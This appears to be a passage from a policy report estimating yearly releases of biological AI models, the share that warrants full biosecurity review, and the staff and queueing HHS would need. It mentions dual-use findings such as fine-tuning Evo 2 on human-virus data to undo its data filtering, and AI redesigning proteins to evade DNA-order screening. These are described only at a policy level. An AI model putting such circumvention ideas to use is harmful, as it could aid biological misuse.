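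The count of 840 models a year is also worldwide, so a US agency would have authority over only some of them. Epoch does not give a separate US total in its text. The United States and China together account for most of the models, but Epoch could identify the developers' institutions and countries for only about 72% of the database. Of the models it could identify, 29% involved organizations in more than one country.

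Other problems make the count too low. Epoch couldn't automatically download 643 papers that had passed the first screening. Its staff obtained 478 of them by hand and left out the other 165 because each required a separate purchase. If each of the 165 had described one eligible model, the database would have 1,361 entries, and the yearly rate would rise from 844 to 961.

Models that never appear in a paper are a larger gap. Epoch acknowledges limited insight into what biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies develop in-house, and companies have little reason to describe models that give them an advantage in finding drugs. Epoch's method would also miss most models posted online without a paper. The 165 excluded papers put a rough limit on one error, but there is no comparable way to estimate the number of private or undocumented models.

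### Epoch's earlier database

According to Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation*, Epoch's earlier database of biological models held 368 models on June 1, 2025. The February 2026 database held 1,196, but the two differ in the years they cover, how Epoch chose the models and the types of model it included, so the threefold difference is not a reliable measure of growth over those eight months.

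The older database covers many years of research, including historically important models from before 2020, while the newer one covers only releases since about September 2024. Their periods also overlap, so a model from early 2025 could appear in both, and neither adding nor subtracting the totals gives a meaningful result.

Epoch compiled the older collection mainly through a literature review and did not try to include everything. For an expansion announced in 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov gave priority to recent models that stood out for their capability, scale or scientific impact. In an analysis of 361 models from the collection, Epoch AI said coverage was still low, especially before 2020. If the collection grew from 361 to 368 after that analysis, it gained only seven models, which the field produces in about three days at the newer database's pace. The older total mostly reflects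 how many models Epoch's staff had chosen to document.

The older database also included only models trained directly on biological data. This would exclude agents that only call an existing chatbot, but the newer database counts them.

In earlier work, Villalobos and Atanasov reported a "notable slowdown in biological model development" after 2021, referring to growth in the computing power and data used for training. The number of models released each year can still rise while the largest models grow more slowly.

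To measure growth, Epoch would need to run the same search with the same rules for two separate periods. For example, it could search for models released in the 17 months from September 2022 to January 2024 and compare the result with the existing total. The 840 figure is an average for one period, so it does not show whether releases are rising.

### Other counts

The closest alternative comes from a project by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reported that the project had found 1,131 unique tools from 76 countries. That is close to Epoch's 1,196, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The RAND Europe count has no stated start date, so it may include tools from many years and can't be converted into a yearly rate. The projects also aren't independent, because Epoch adapted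 its categories from the index and started with search terms from its collaborators at RAND Europe and the Centre. If those terms missed some type of model, both counts could have missed it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools. The survey is probably a version of Epoch's older database rather than a separate estimate, because the totals are close and both sources put the share of models with safeguards at about 3% or less.

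Catalogs of models are also incomplete. *Biological Foundation Models*, an online index for researchers, listed 323 models and resources on June 20, 2026. It focuses on large models that support many tasks and includes older ones such as ESM-2. EMBL-EBI's *BioAIrepo*, a site where scientists can share models, is a pilot with a curated first collection. Neither is designed to count every release.

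There is also no regular official count. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* says that existing assessments are mostly static and that no dedicated global observatory follows the field. RAND is developing one that is eventually supposed to search the web automatically and detect new tools in near real time. It could produce a monthly count under consistent rules, which would show whether releases were increasing.

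### The trend in 2026

The evidence since February 2026 is mostly qualitative. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, found steady, incremental progress in biological tools, based on expert interviews through the beginning of April. The experts expected this progress to continue for the next 6 to 18 months. Zakaria described every category of tool as growing rapidly. Neither source gives a yearly number of new models.

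Several developments should increase the number. NTI reported that coding agents, which write, run and fix software with little human help, had made it easier to use biological tools and create new ones. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, warned in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* that people without expertise may use agents to assemble or adapt tools for narrow tasks, but it did not estimate how many were doing so. Commercial interest is also growing. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, in April 2026, and Anthropic bought a drug-discovery startup.

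Specialized models also remain useful. NTI cited a 2025 comparison in which large DNA models were worse than specialized ones at predicting gene activity, though the results suggested that fine-tuning might close the gap. Scientists therefore have a reason to produce a separate model for each task, either by training a small one from scratch or by fine-tuning a large one.

Other changes could reduce the number of models released each year. US research funding cuts left some laboratories able to continue existing projects but not start new ones, and universities build most of the models in Epoch's database. Some new models also replace several old ones. The University of Washington's RFdiffusion3, a protein design model from December 2025, does work that once took several specialized models.

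Epoch's search of papers may miss growth in the number of new models if more of them go unpublished. NTI noted that companies such as Isomorphic Labs do not give outsiders access to their latest models, and it saw signs that innovation was moving from universities to industry. People who ask a coding agent to fine-tune ESM-2 for a single project may also never write a paper about the result. Published research has been a reasonable stand-in for new models only because most developers have been academics who publish.

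### Low, central and high estimates

The estimates below are for new models worldwide in a year, including harmless ones as well as any that might deserve a closer look.

| Estimate | Models a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | Leaves out chatbots and fine-tuned models, then removes another quarter |
| Central | 840 | Epoch's full database over 17 months |
| High | 1,500 | Adds the 165 excluded papers, assumes a 14-month period, then adds 30% |

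The central estimate uses Epoch's count without corrections. Agents, variants and wrongly included papers inflate the count, while missing private models and excluded papers reduce it. The available information doesn't show which effect is larger, so any correction would be a guess.

For the low estimate, removing the 22 or so chatbots and 253 fine-tuned models leaves about 921 entries, or 650 a year. Removing another quarter to allow for agents, variants and screening errors leaves about 490, which rounds to 500. The quarter is a judgment, since Epoch doesn't report the numbers needed to calculate it. Leaving out fine-tuned models makes sense only if a reviewer could cover them through their base models. Fine-tuning can give a model abilities that its base model lacked, so this estimate shows how small the workload might be under generous assumptions.

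The high estimate begins with 1,361 models, the total if each of the 165 excluded papers had described one eligible model. That total covers 14 months, which works out to about 1,170 models a year. Adding 30% for private models, models without papers and growth during 2026 gives about 1,520, which rounds to 1,500. The 30% is also a judgment, and it does not allow for a surge in models that people make with coding agents for their own use. If those counted as releases, 1,500 could be far too low, but most would never reach a public site where a regulator could find them.

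## How many of those models would warrant a close review?

Roughly 35 of the 840 or so new models a year probably deserve a full review, in which experts assess a single model's risks, benefits and safeguards. HHS probably funds about seven of them. The evidence behind both figures is thin. With different assumptions about risk and funding, the worldwide number could be anywhere from 10 to about 130, and the HHS-funded number anywhere from one to 47.

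Most biological models offer no obvious route to serious harm. A model that predicts which enzymes survive heat, for example, is little help to someone trying to make a virus spread faster. In its July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum concentrated on tools that help people design, engineer or optimize biological material, and set aside many that only classify, interpret or check data. It is harder to identify the few dangerous models among the design and prediction tools.

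### How the Global Risk Index scores tools

The most detailed attempt to answer this question is the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published in 2025. Its team began with 1,131 tools: 890 from a literature search, 196 from experts' suggestions and 45 from a targeted search. According to Zakaria's slides, the team shortlisted 367 that might have capabilities at the frontier of the field, then chose 57 of those for detailed assessment. The team wanted the 57 to cover a range of tasks, tool types and capabilities relevant to misuse.

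The team scored each of the 57 tools on what it could contribute to making a harmful pathogen or toxin (misuse-relevant capability), how far developers have taken it beyond a prototype (maturity), and how easily outsiders can get it (availability). Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a proposal from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, note that the index has a separate list of worrying capabilities for each category of tool and rates them from "very low" to "critical".

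A composite score combines the three. Suppose two models rank a virus's likely escape mutations equally well, but one is a finished package on a public website and the other is a prototype on its makers' computers. The public one is easier to misuse, so it would score higher.

The team used the composite score to sort the tools into three classes. It rated 13 tools Red, meaning that it recommends action, and 15 Amber, which RAND says calls for a case-by-case follow-up assessment. It saw no need for immediate action on the other 29.

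RAND says several of the Red tools have capabilities such as predicting mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. The team did not publish the names of the 57 tools. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper from a three-day hackathon, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a deliberate choice to avoid publishing a guide to the most dangerous software. They also report that protein engineering has more tools in need of immediate action than any other category. A reviewer who looked only at models of pathogens would therefore miss some of the tools that most worried the index's team.

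Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field, that 8 of the 13 Red tools, the most dangerous class, are already fully open source (61.5%). Of all 57 tools, 47 (82.5%) have at least one open component. The index's team found no correlation between how dangerous a tool's capabilities were and how easy it was to get, so developers of the riskiest tools do not seem to have restricted access more than others.

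The figure of 8 in 13 may overstate how open the most capable tools are, because a tool's availability raises its score. A powerful tool that its makers kept private could have been rated Amber. A review today could do little about the eight open tools because, as Hanke and colleagues point out, once developers publish a model's weights, nobody can withdraw the copies or add safeguards to them. To make a difference, reviewers would have to see a model before its release.

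### From 57 tools to all new models

Thirteen of the 57 tools (23%) were Red. The share among ordinary models must be lower, because the team picked the 57 from the most capable tools it could find, and partly for the ways people could misuse them. Applying 23% to 840 new models a year therefore gives an estimate that is far too high, about 190 Red models.

The numbers at each stage of the selection give a rough range. At the low end, suppose that no tool outside the 57 would score Red:

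13 ÷ 1,131 ≈ 1.1%, or about 10 models a year

At the high end, suppose that the other 310 tools on the shortlist are as risky as the 57, and that none of the 764 tools off the shortlist would score Red:

13 ÷ 57 × 367 ≈ 84 tools

84 ÷ 1,131 ≈ 7.4%, or about 62 models a year

Neither figure is a strict limit. A specialized model of one virus could be dangerous without being at the frontier of the field, so some of the 764 might also score Red. The low figure is probably too low for new models, because the catalog contains older tools, while most of the 57 came out in the 18 months before the research. Chan and colleagues report that almost as many tools appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. If about half the catalog is recent and all 13 Red tools are in that half, about 2.3% of recent tools are Red, which would mean 19 models a year.

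Training data provides a check independent of the index. Epoch AI found that 38 models, or 3.8% of those with known training data, used GISAID, an archive of virus sequences. That share would be about 32 models a year. GISAID use is only a rough indicator of danger, but 3.8% is near the middle of the range from the index, so 4% is a reasonable central estimate.

The index has 28 Red and Amber tools together. Including the Amber tools raises the shares from the same two calculations to 2.5% and 16%, or about 21 and 134 models a year. There is a good argument for including them, because a case-by-case follow-up is close to a full review, but a follow-up might need only an hour to show that a tool is harmless.

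Hanke and colleagues expect that the reviews they propose would apply to "only a small fraction" of biological models, and say most models so far pose no substantial risk. They cite the index for the second point, so it does not independently confirm the estimate.

Developers' own precautions are a poor guide to which models are risky. Epoch found documented risk assessments for 2.5% of its 1,196 models, or about 30, and frontier chatbots made up 60% of those. Only about 12 other models in 17 months had formal assessments done by their developers before release. At a central estimate of 4%, about 48 models in the database would warrant a full review. Even if all 12 assessments covered models in that group, the other 36 would have none. A proposal for P3CO review, by contrast, includes a risk-benefit analysis.

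RAND's Risk Index Observatory could eventually replace these rough calculations. A language model specialized in the field would read each new tool's technical description, do an initial risk screening and help decide which tools experts should examine. The public would see summaries, while trusted government users would get detailed assessments. RAND also plans a calculator that would estimate a model's risk from the features and release plans that developers enter, though it stresses that the estimate would not certify a model as safe.

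If the Observatory works as planned, it could show what share of all new tools scores Red, which would be more useful than another assessment of the best-known ones. Until then, the results for the 57 tools remain the best evidence.

### How many are American, and how many does HHS fund?

HHS reviews experiments when deciding whether to fund them. A review of models that worked the same way would cover only those HHS funds, so the next step is to estimate how many of the world's new models are American and how many of those receive HHS funding.

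The United States and China together account for most of Epoch's models. Manlangit and colleagues note that the United States contributes more tools to the Global Risk Index than any other country. If it also ranks first in Epoch's database, it has more than half of the two countries' combined share, and therefore more than a quarter of all the models.

The American share is higher in a direct count. Manlangit and colleagues took 361 models from an Epoch dataset and assigned 103 of them to countries based on where the corresponding author worked. They linked 42 of the 103 (41%) to American institutions and 11 to British ones. The count is weak evidence because the team did it during a hackathon, left 258 models without a country, and covered only protein engineering. They also acknowledge that their set omits influential protein models such as ESM-2 because Epoch had put them in a different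 category.

Shared projects make up about 29% of the models with known makers, which complicates the count further. The hackathon team's method would count a model with a corresponding author in Toronto and a co-author in Boston as Canadian, though American money may have paid for part of it. All of this is consistent with a central estimate that 40% of the models are American, with a range from 25% to 50%. That would be about 335 of the 840 new models a year.

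The HHS-funded share is much less certain, because Epoch's database does not record who paid for a model. Most of the models come from universities, and HHS, through NIH, pays for much of the biomedical research at American universities. But companies, foundations and other federal agencies also pay for models, and some are cheap enough for a graduate student to train without a dedicated grant. HHS plausibly funded about half of the American models, with a range from 30% to 70%. These percentages are assumptions. Checking the funding statements in the papers could replace them with a count.

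840 × 0.40 × 0.50 ≈ 170 HHS-funded models a year

The low assumptions for both shares give about 63 models a year, and the high ones give about 290. These figures include harmless models. Applying the 4% risk share to 170 models gives about seven a year that would deserve a full review.

That last step assumes that HHS funds risky models about as often as harmless ones, which may be wrong in either direction. HHS is a leading funder of infectious disease research, so it may support a larger share of pathogen models than of protein or drug models. But the most capable models are more likely to come from companies, whose work HHS grants would rarely cover. Epoch found that corporations are much more prominent among its 72 notable models than in the database as a whole.

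### Are the risky models really dangerous?

A full review makes sense for a Red tool only if the tool could add materially to the danger, and specialists disagree about how much current tools do.

Some of the people who build the tools are also worried. Hanke and colleagues quote the protein designer David Baker and the geneticist George Church, who wrote that computational protein design "is vulnerable to misuse and the production of dangerous biological agents". Nearly 200 protein design scientists have signed a statement acknowledging the risk and committing to precautions. Experts ranked predicting immune escape and predicting which hosts a virus can infect among the capabilities that concerned them most. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) cites other researchers who think it highly likely that AI tools will significantly help people develop chemical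 or biological weapons.

NTI reached a similar conclusion from an exercise about a fictional pandemic that attackers created with the help of AI and biological tools, and called such misuse a "plausible near-term risk". The exercise is evidence that technical experts and counterterrorism professionals found the scenario believable, but it did not test whether any existing model could do what the scenario required.

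Skeptics argue that claims about danger go beyond the evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed research on whether chatbots could help people find information and plan an attack, and whether biological tools could help them make new agents. It found that many of the studies were speculative or had immature, poorly documented methods, and it concluded that neither kind of AI posed an immediate risk. Because weak studies can neither prove a danger nor rule one out, the review called for better experiments.

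The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, found in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that biological AI tools can design individual molecules with chosen properties but have limited ability to model and predict how a pathogen causes disease. A virus is much harder to design than a protein because many of its traits have to work together. For instance, a change that helps it escape antibodies might make it worse at entering cells.

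*Virologist Opinions*, a paper on how to govern AI in risky biology, argues that looking only at the theoretical potential for misuse may exaggerate the risk, and that badly designed rules could hold back useful work without making anyone safer. US oversight of dangerous research has usually dealt with how scientists apply a technology rather than restricting the technology itself.

Some of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares the National Academies' report with a RAND report that gave a much stronger warning. Both reports could be right, because the National Academies studied specialized design tools, while RAND mainly studied chatbots, which it found were rapidly approaching expert-level performance in biology.

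The Global Risk Index rates tools on whether they could help with a step toward harm, while the National Academies' report focuses more on whether tools can handle the complexity of a whole pathogen. A model that predicts escape mutations well could therefore be rated Red in the index and still be far from able to design a pandemic virus.

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports parts of both positions. In one project, scientists used the Evo and Evo 2 models to write complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory, according to Chan and colleagues. This was a real advance, but the scientists started from a small, well-studied virus that does not infect people, and a later study found that Evo 2 could produce working viruses only when their sequences were close to known ones. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which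 AI designed a new human pathogen that laboratory tests then confirmed.

Microsoft researchers showed that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders no longer recognized them. Hanke and colleagues add that the software's makers could update it to catch such designs, and that the redesigned proteins were not active enough in laboratory tests. The designs were therefore less dangerous than they looked on a computer.

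Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. To test this safeguard, other researchers fine-tuned the model on data from 110 harmful human-infecting viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. A reviewer could correctly approve the original model and miss the danger in the fine-tuned version, which is one reason to count fine-tuned models separately in the estimate.

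Laboratory work remains a major obstacle, although the best evidence on this concerns chatbots. In a randomized study of 153 participants, access to mid-2025 chatbots did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. In a 2026 study conducted entirely on computers, novices with chatbots were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI currently helps more with digital work than with physical work, but they also report an analysis according to which the laboratory barrier is overstated.

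AI agents may make biological tools more dangerous by running them for people who could not do so themselves. Zakaria also says this kind of integration could lower the barriers to misuse. In a benchmark that Chan and colleagues describe, all the agents tested beat the median human expert on tasks that included designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. A biological model can therefore become more dangerous after its release as better agents become available, even if nobody changes the model.

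The evidence suggests that existing models can make certain steps easier but that none can take a user from an idea to a pandemic pathogen. That supports reviewing the small group with the most worrying capabilities rather than every model. The size of that group could also change quickly. Luhachack, Connell and Berger (2026) explain in *From capability uplift to capability governance* that the National Academies proposed an "if–then" approach of watching for observable signs that new capabilities are emerging. This is useful because even a panel that judged present tools to be limited did not expect them to stay that way.

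### The estimate and its assumptions

The dispute affects how many models a reviewer should examine. If HHS reviewed only models that could design a new pandemic virus by themselves, the National Academies' findings imply that it would have almost none to review today. If it reviewed models that make an important step much easier, the Red class would be the best available guide. Adding the Amber class would bring in models whose danger is less clear.

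The low and central columns below use the Red class, and the high column adds the Amber class. All the estimates start from 840 new models a year.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new models that merit full review | 1.1% | 4% | 16% |
| **Models a year, worldwide** | **10** | **34** | **134** |
| American share | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| American models a year | 2 | 13 | 67 |
| HHS-funded share of American models | 30% | 50% | 70% |
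| **HHS-funded models a year** | **1** | **7** | **47** |

The low column assumes that the index's team found every Red tool in its catalog. The high column assumes that the whole shortlist is as risky as the 57 finalists and that every Amber tool deserves a full review. Each column combines several assumptions that push its estimate in one direction, so the true figure is more likely to be near the center than at either end.

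All three columns are also based on the assumption that the index and Epoch count in the same way. But the index's team may have treated variants that Epoch lists separately as one tool, in which case some of the 34 would be versions of the same model that experts could review together. A second assumption is that the index's risk share, which comes from tools released up to about 2025, still applies to new models. Better models and better agents would push that share up.

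The central estimate also depends on the total number of models a year. It falls to 20 models worldwide and four with HHS funding at the low total of 500, and rises to 60 and 12 at the high total of 1,500.

The share of models that merit full review is the weakest number in the table and the one a modest study could improve most. If the index's team scored 300 models drawn at random from Epoch's database and rated 12 of them Red, the central share would still be 4%. The 95% confidence interval, however, would run from about 2% to 7%, or roughly 19 to 58 models a year worldwide.

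## How many staff would reviewing every model take?

Reviewing all 840 or so new biological AI models a year would take about 28 full-time reviewers if each review needed 40 hours, and about 140 if it needed 200. Both hour figures are assumptions, since HHS has not published how long its experts spend on a case. HHS could probably afford the smaller team, but getting a committee to decide every case would be harder. If a single committee reviewed cases one at a time for two weeks each, a model that arrived at the end of the first year would wait about 31 years.

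### What one full review involves

The P3CO criteria suit laboratory experiments, and only some carry over to models. Reviewers could still ask whether the science is sound, whether the work is ethical and whether the benefits justify the risks. Laboratory containment wouldn't apply, because a model can't infect the people who work on it. Reviewers would ask instead whether the developers can protect the weights from theft, if they plan to keep them private.

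Reviewers would have to reinterpret two of the P3CO criteria to apply them to models. One is whether a pathogen is a credible source of a pandemic. For a model, they would ask what it could help someone do to a pathogen. The other is whether there is a safer way to answer the same scientific question. For a model, that might mean leaving viruses that infect humans out of the training data, or letting scientists use the model through a website without downloading it.

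The criteria on communication and continued oversight would matter more for a model than for an experiment. An agency can add conditions to a grant halfway through, as NIH did with the EcoHealth Alliance, but not to a model that thousands of people have already copied. A review could therefore mainly influence whether and how the developers publish the weights.

Reviewing a model would combine two tasks that Epoch AI distinguishes in its report on the database. A risk assessment is a formal process for deciding whether to release a model, such as threat modeling or consulting biosecurity experts. A risk-related evaluation tests whether the model can do something dangerous, for example by measuring how well it generates pathogen sequences. Developers reported at least one of the two for only 3% of the models, so HHS reviewers would usually have neither to work from, nor the risk-benefit analysis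 that comes with a P3CO proposal.

A reviewer would first find out what data the model was trained on. A model trained on protein structures raises different questions from one trained on measurements of how well altered flu viruses infect cells. Epoch could not identify the training data for 187 of its 1,196 models, and developers shared the data for only 46%. In many cases the reviewer would have to write to the developers and wait for an answer. But many models use the same public archives, so a team could reuse its notes on an archive it had already examined.

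Testing what the model can do would take longer. The reviewer would have to get the software running, choose tasks that bear on misuse and compare the model's output with existing laboratory results. For a model that ranks escape mutations, the reviewer could check the ranking against published measurements for a well-studied virus. Computing power would rarely be a problem, because most of the models in Epoch's database are small by modern standards. The hard part is choosing what to compare the model with. If a free tool already ranks the mutations just as well, releasing another one adds little danger.

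AI agents add to the testing. The Frontier Model Forum recommends evaluating agents and biological tools together, because the combination may have abilities that neither shows alone. It wants tests of whether an agent can choose the right tool, run a series of steps without help, and rebuild a restricted tool from published papers. If a reviewer tested both the original model and a fine-tuned copy with three different agents, one model would need six rounds of testing.

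Judging safeguards would be quick for most models, because Epoch found documented safeguards in only 1.4% of models other than frontier chatbots, or about 16 models. About a third of those 16 rely on filtering dangerous sequences out of the training data. Fine-tuning can partly undo this, as it did for Evo 2. To find out how easily, a reviewer would have to collect the missing sequences, fine-tune the model and test it again. The resulting model would be more dangerous than the one submitted, so the reviewer would have to store it securely.

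The last step is to weigh benefits against risks. A drug company, a vaccine laboratory and a graduate student may all have uses for the same model, and many of those uses won't exist yet at the time of the review. P3CO reviewers face a similar problem with experiments, but they judge a single stated purpose, while a model may have hundreds.

### How many hours that takes

The published sources closest to this work describe its steps but not how many hours they take. Epoch's report names two biology-specific systems whose developers assessed or tested them for risk before release, Evo 2 and Google's AI Co-Scientist, but doesn't give the time spent on either. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on agents recommends tests without giving the time they take. For the four P3CO cases, the longest possible durations range from 13 to 27 months, but these are calendar times that include weeks when no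 one was working on the file.

The 40-hour and 200-hour figures come from adding up plausible times for each step. The 40-hour figure covers a competent expert check. The 200-hour figure covers something closer to P3CO review, with a full panel and tests of fine-tuned versions and agents.

| Step | Shorter review | Longer review |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and read about the training data | 6 hours | 20 hours |
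| Test what the model can do | 12 hours | 100 hours |
| Judge the safeguards | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| Weigh risks and benefits, and write the assessment | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| Panel members read the file and discuss it | 10 hours | 40 hours |
| **Total** | **40 hours** | **200 hours** |

In the longer review, the 100 hours of testing include 40 to set up the model and design the tests, and 10 for each of the six rounds. The panel's 40 hours assume that ten people each spend four hours on a case, which is as much time as the whole shorter review takes. The panel has ten people because the P3CO Framework lists ten disciplines that the group should include, from biosafety to law and ethics, according to GAO's audit of the review's first five years, *HHS Could Improve Oversight of Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2023).

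Forty hours is more than enough to review a model that predicts which enzymes survive heat, but 200 may be too few for one that predicts how a flu virus could evade immunity. Since most new models are harmless, a sensible agency would probably average closer to 40 hours per model. An agency that treated every model like a P3CO case would average closer to 200.

If HHS used a language model to extract the training data from each paper, as Epoch did, the first step of the shorter review might take one hour instead of six. Coding agents could probably also install a model and run routine tests, but a person would still have to decide which tests matter and whether to believe the results.

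HHS could also have developers write the first risk-benefit assessment of their models, as scientists and their institutions already do for experiments under the July 2026 policy. HHS's reviewers would then only have to read and question the assessments. The total work would not shrink, however, and much of it would fall on university laboratories that have no biosecurity staff.

### The staffing formula

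The number of reviewers follows from the number of models and the hours for each:

reviewers = (models a year × hours per review) ÷ (working hours a year × share of time usable)

Federal pay rules count 2,087 hours in a work year. Holidays and four weeks of leave reduce that to about 1,840, and sick leave, training and staff meetings could plausibly reduce it to 1,500. Reviewers also answer questions from developers and Congress, keep up with research and revise guidance. If those duties take 20% of the 1,500 hours, each reviewer has 1,200 hours a year for cases.

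For the central count of 840 models and a 40-hour review:

840 × 40 = 33,600 hours of work a year

33,600 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 22 reviewers with all their time usable

33,600 ÷ 1,200 = 28 reviewers with 80% usable

The same calculation for the low and high counts of new models gives a wide range.

| Models a year | Hours per review | Reviewers, all time usable | Reviewers, 80% usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 | 13 | 17 |
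| 840 | 40 | 22 | 28 |
| 1,500 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| 500 | 200 | 67 | 83 |
| 840 | 200 | 112 | 140 |
| 1,500 | 200 | 200 | 250 |

The depth of the review affects staffing more than the number of models does, because the longer review takes five times as many hours as the shorter one, while the high count of models is three times the low one. At 840 models a year and 80% usable time, each extra hour in the average review requires another 0.7 of a staff member, so HHS would need seven more people if reviewers added ten hours of agent testing to every review.

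These numbers cover models worldwide, but a US agency could not make a laboratory in Shanghai submit its models for review. If HHS reviewed every model it funds, probably about 170 a year, it would need about six reviewers for 40-hour reviews and 28 for 200-hour reviews. A team of six is small enough for HHS to set up without a new law or office.

The formula counts each model once, at its release. But a model can become more dangerous later as agents improve, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends reassessing risks continuously. If reviewers looked at every model again two years after its release and spent half as long on it as the first time, the workload would rise by 50% from the third year on, which would require 42 reviewers instead of 28.

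Reviewing the 1,196 models already in Epoch's database would take one person about 40 years at 40 hours per model, or 200 years at the longer review length. For the 23% with open weights, reviewers would mostly be documenting risks, because released weights can't be recalled.

Salaries would not be the main obstacle. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026), its budget request for 2027, lists an average salary of $163,104 for staff on the government's general pay scale. Civilian benefits add about 32%, so a reviewer would cost about $215,000 a year. A team of 28 would cost about $6 million a year and a team of 140 about $30 million, before offices, computers and managers. ASPR's total budget for 2026 is $3.7 billion. A 40-hour review would cost about $7,200 and a 200-hour review about $36,000. The longer review could cost more than making the model, since some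 models in Epoch's database needed only about a day on one graphics processor.

### Why cases would wait

Having enough reviewers for the average year does not mean that decisions come quickly. The number of open cases depends on how long each one stays in review, through a rule that the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961:

cases in progress = cases that arrive a year × years each case spends in review

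The number of open cases equals the number of models submitted per year times the length of a review in years. If 840 models arrive in a year and each review takes six months from submission to decision, HHS would have 840 × 0.5 = 420 open cases at any time, or 15 for each of 28 reviewers. If HHS met the 90-day target that the July 2026 policy sets for its new review body, it would have about 207 open cases, or about seven per reviewer.

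A reviewer with 1,200 usable hours a year and only one case could finish a 40-hour review in about 12 days. The rest of the six months would be spent waiting for the developers to reply, for the reviewer to finish other work or for a panel to meet. Extra reviewers would shorten only the wait caused by reviewers' other work.

The panel is the worst bottleneck. If one committee decided every case and spent two weeks on each, it would clear 26 a year, however many staff prepared the files. With 840 new models in the first year, 814 would be left over at the end of it, and the last of those would wait about 31 years. The committee could not keep up even with the 34 or so models a year that probably merit a full review.

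HHS could run several committees at once. At two weeks a case, keeping up with 840 models a year would take 33 committees, or 330 members if each committee had one for each of the Framework's ten disciplines. Alternatively, a single committee that met for a full day every week could give each model half an hour. That is enough time to approve a reviewer's recommendation but hardly enough to question it, so the individual reviewer would in effect make the decision.

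A committee also becomes slow well before it reaches its capacity. Models do not arrive evenly through the year, and some are harder to judge than others. When the committee has spare time, it can absorb a busy month. When it has almost none, a busy month leaves a queue that lasts for much of the year. The simplest standard model of a queue, in which cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, gives:

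average time to a decision = time per case ÷ (1 − share of capacity in use)

For a committee that needs two weeks a case on average, the formula gives these results:

| Cases a year | Share of capacity in use | Average time to a decision | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 50% | 4 weeks | 1 |
| 21 | 80% | 10 weeks | 4 |
| 23 | 90% | 20 weeks | 9 |
| 25 | 95% | 40 weeks | 19 |
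| 26 or more | 100% | No limit | No limit |

Going from 21 cases a year to 25 makes the average wait four times as long. The exact figures depend on how uneven the work is. If every case took exactly two weeks, the average time at 90% of capacity would be about 11 weeks instead of 20, but delays would still rise steeply as the committee approached 26 cases a year.

The staffing formula therefore gives a minimum. At 40 hours a case, 28 reviewers would have only enough time for an average year, so a queue would form and never reliably clear. With the same caseload, 31 reviewers would be busy about 90% of the time, and a new case would wait about two days for a free reviewer, under the same assumptions about random arrivals. A large pool handles a busy week much better than a committee because a case waits only when all 31 people are occupied. The longer review would need about 156 reviewers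 to have the same margin.

Unlike a committee, individual reviewers can therefore work at close to full capacity. HHS's group received about one referral every two years, so it never reached the limit on how much a committee can review. A version of P3CO review that kept the group and only added staff would reach that limit almost immediately.

### The people HHS has

Members of the P3CO group also hold other jobs. CDC officials told GAO that they include senior staff from the Federal Select Agent Program. This arrangement works for four cases in nine years. If ten officials each spent four hours on every one of 840 models, the reviews would take 33,600 hours a year, or 28 full-time jobs, not counting any testing.

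The group's coordinators work at ASPR. In 2020, ASPR had a Division of Biosafety, Biosecurity, and Countering Biological Threats inside its Office of Policy and Planning. The 2026 budget gives that office $14.9 million and 37 full-time positions, 33 civilian and four military. If the division is still part of the office, its staff are only some of those 37. A team of 28 model reviewers would be about three-quarters the size of the whole office, and a team of 140 would be almost four times its size.

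ASPR's 2027 request would merge that line into a single management budget with 734 positions, which would cover coordinating biosafety and biosecurity policy among other tasks. Not all 734 people would be available to review models, because about 60% of the positions belong to the program that develops medical countermeasures and to the Strategic National Stockpile, which have their own work.

The budget documents may also overstate the staff. They show 950 positions at ASPR in each of 2025, 2026 and 2027, but in October Fortune (2025) listed ASPR among the HHS agencies facing staff cuts, citing current and former employees. HHS's plan for a government shutdown, last reviewed in January 2026, would keep 663 ASPR employees at work, or 72% of the staff, which implies a workforce of about 920. The gap of about 30 is small, but it is roughly the size of the smaller review team.

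ASPR's place in the department has been uncertain too. In *A Little-Known Agency With a Big Role in Disaster Response*, NOTUS reported on Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s plan to put ASPR under the CDC and quoted former officials who thought this would damage its work. HHS's budget request for 2026 would have moved some ASPR programs into a new staff division. By April 2026 ASPR was again requesting its own budget as a separate agency. This uncertainty makes it difficult to start a program there that depends on experienced staff.

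NIH's science-policy office would be the other obvious choice to review models, but it already has a lot of work. In August 2026 NIH released a draft biosafety policy to replace its long-standing rules on experiments with altered genes, and took comments until October 19. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) also committed HHS and NIH to write the guidance on the July policy, but that guidance had not appeared publicly by early December. The delay could be due to a staff shortage or to disagreement between agencies.

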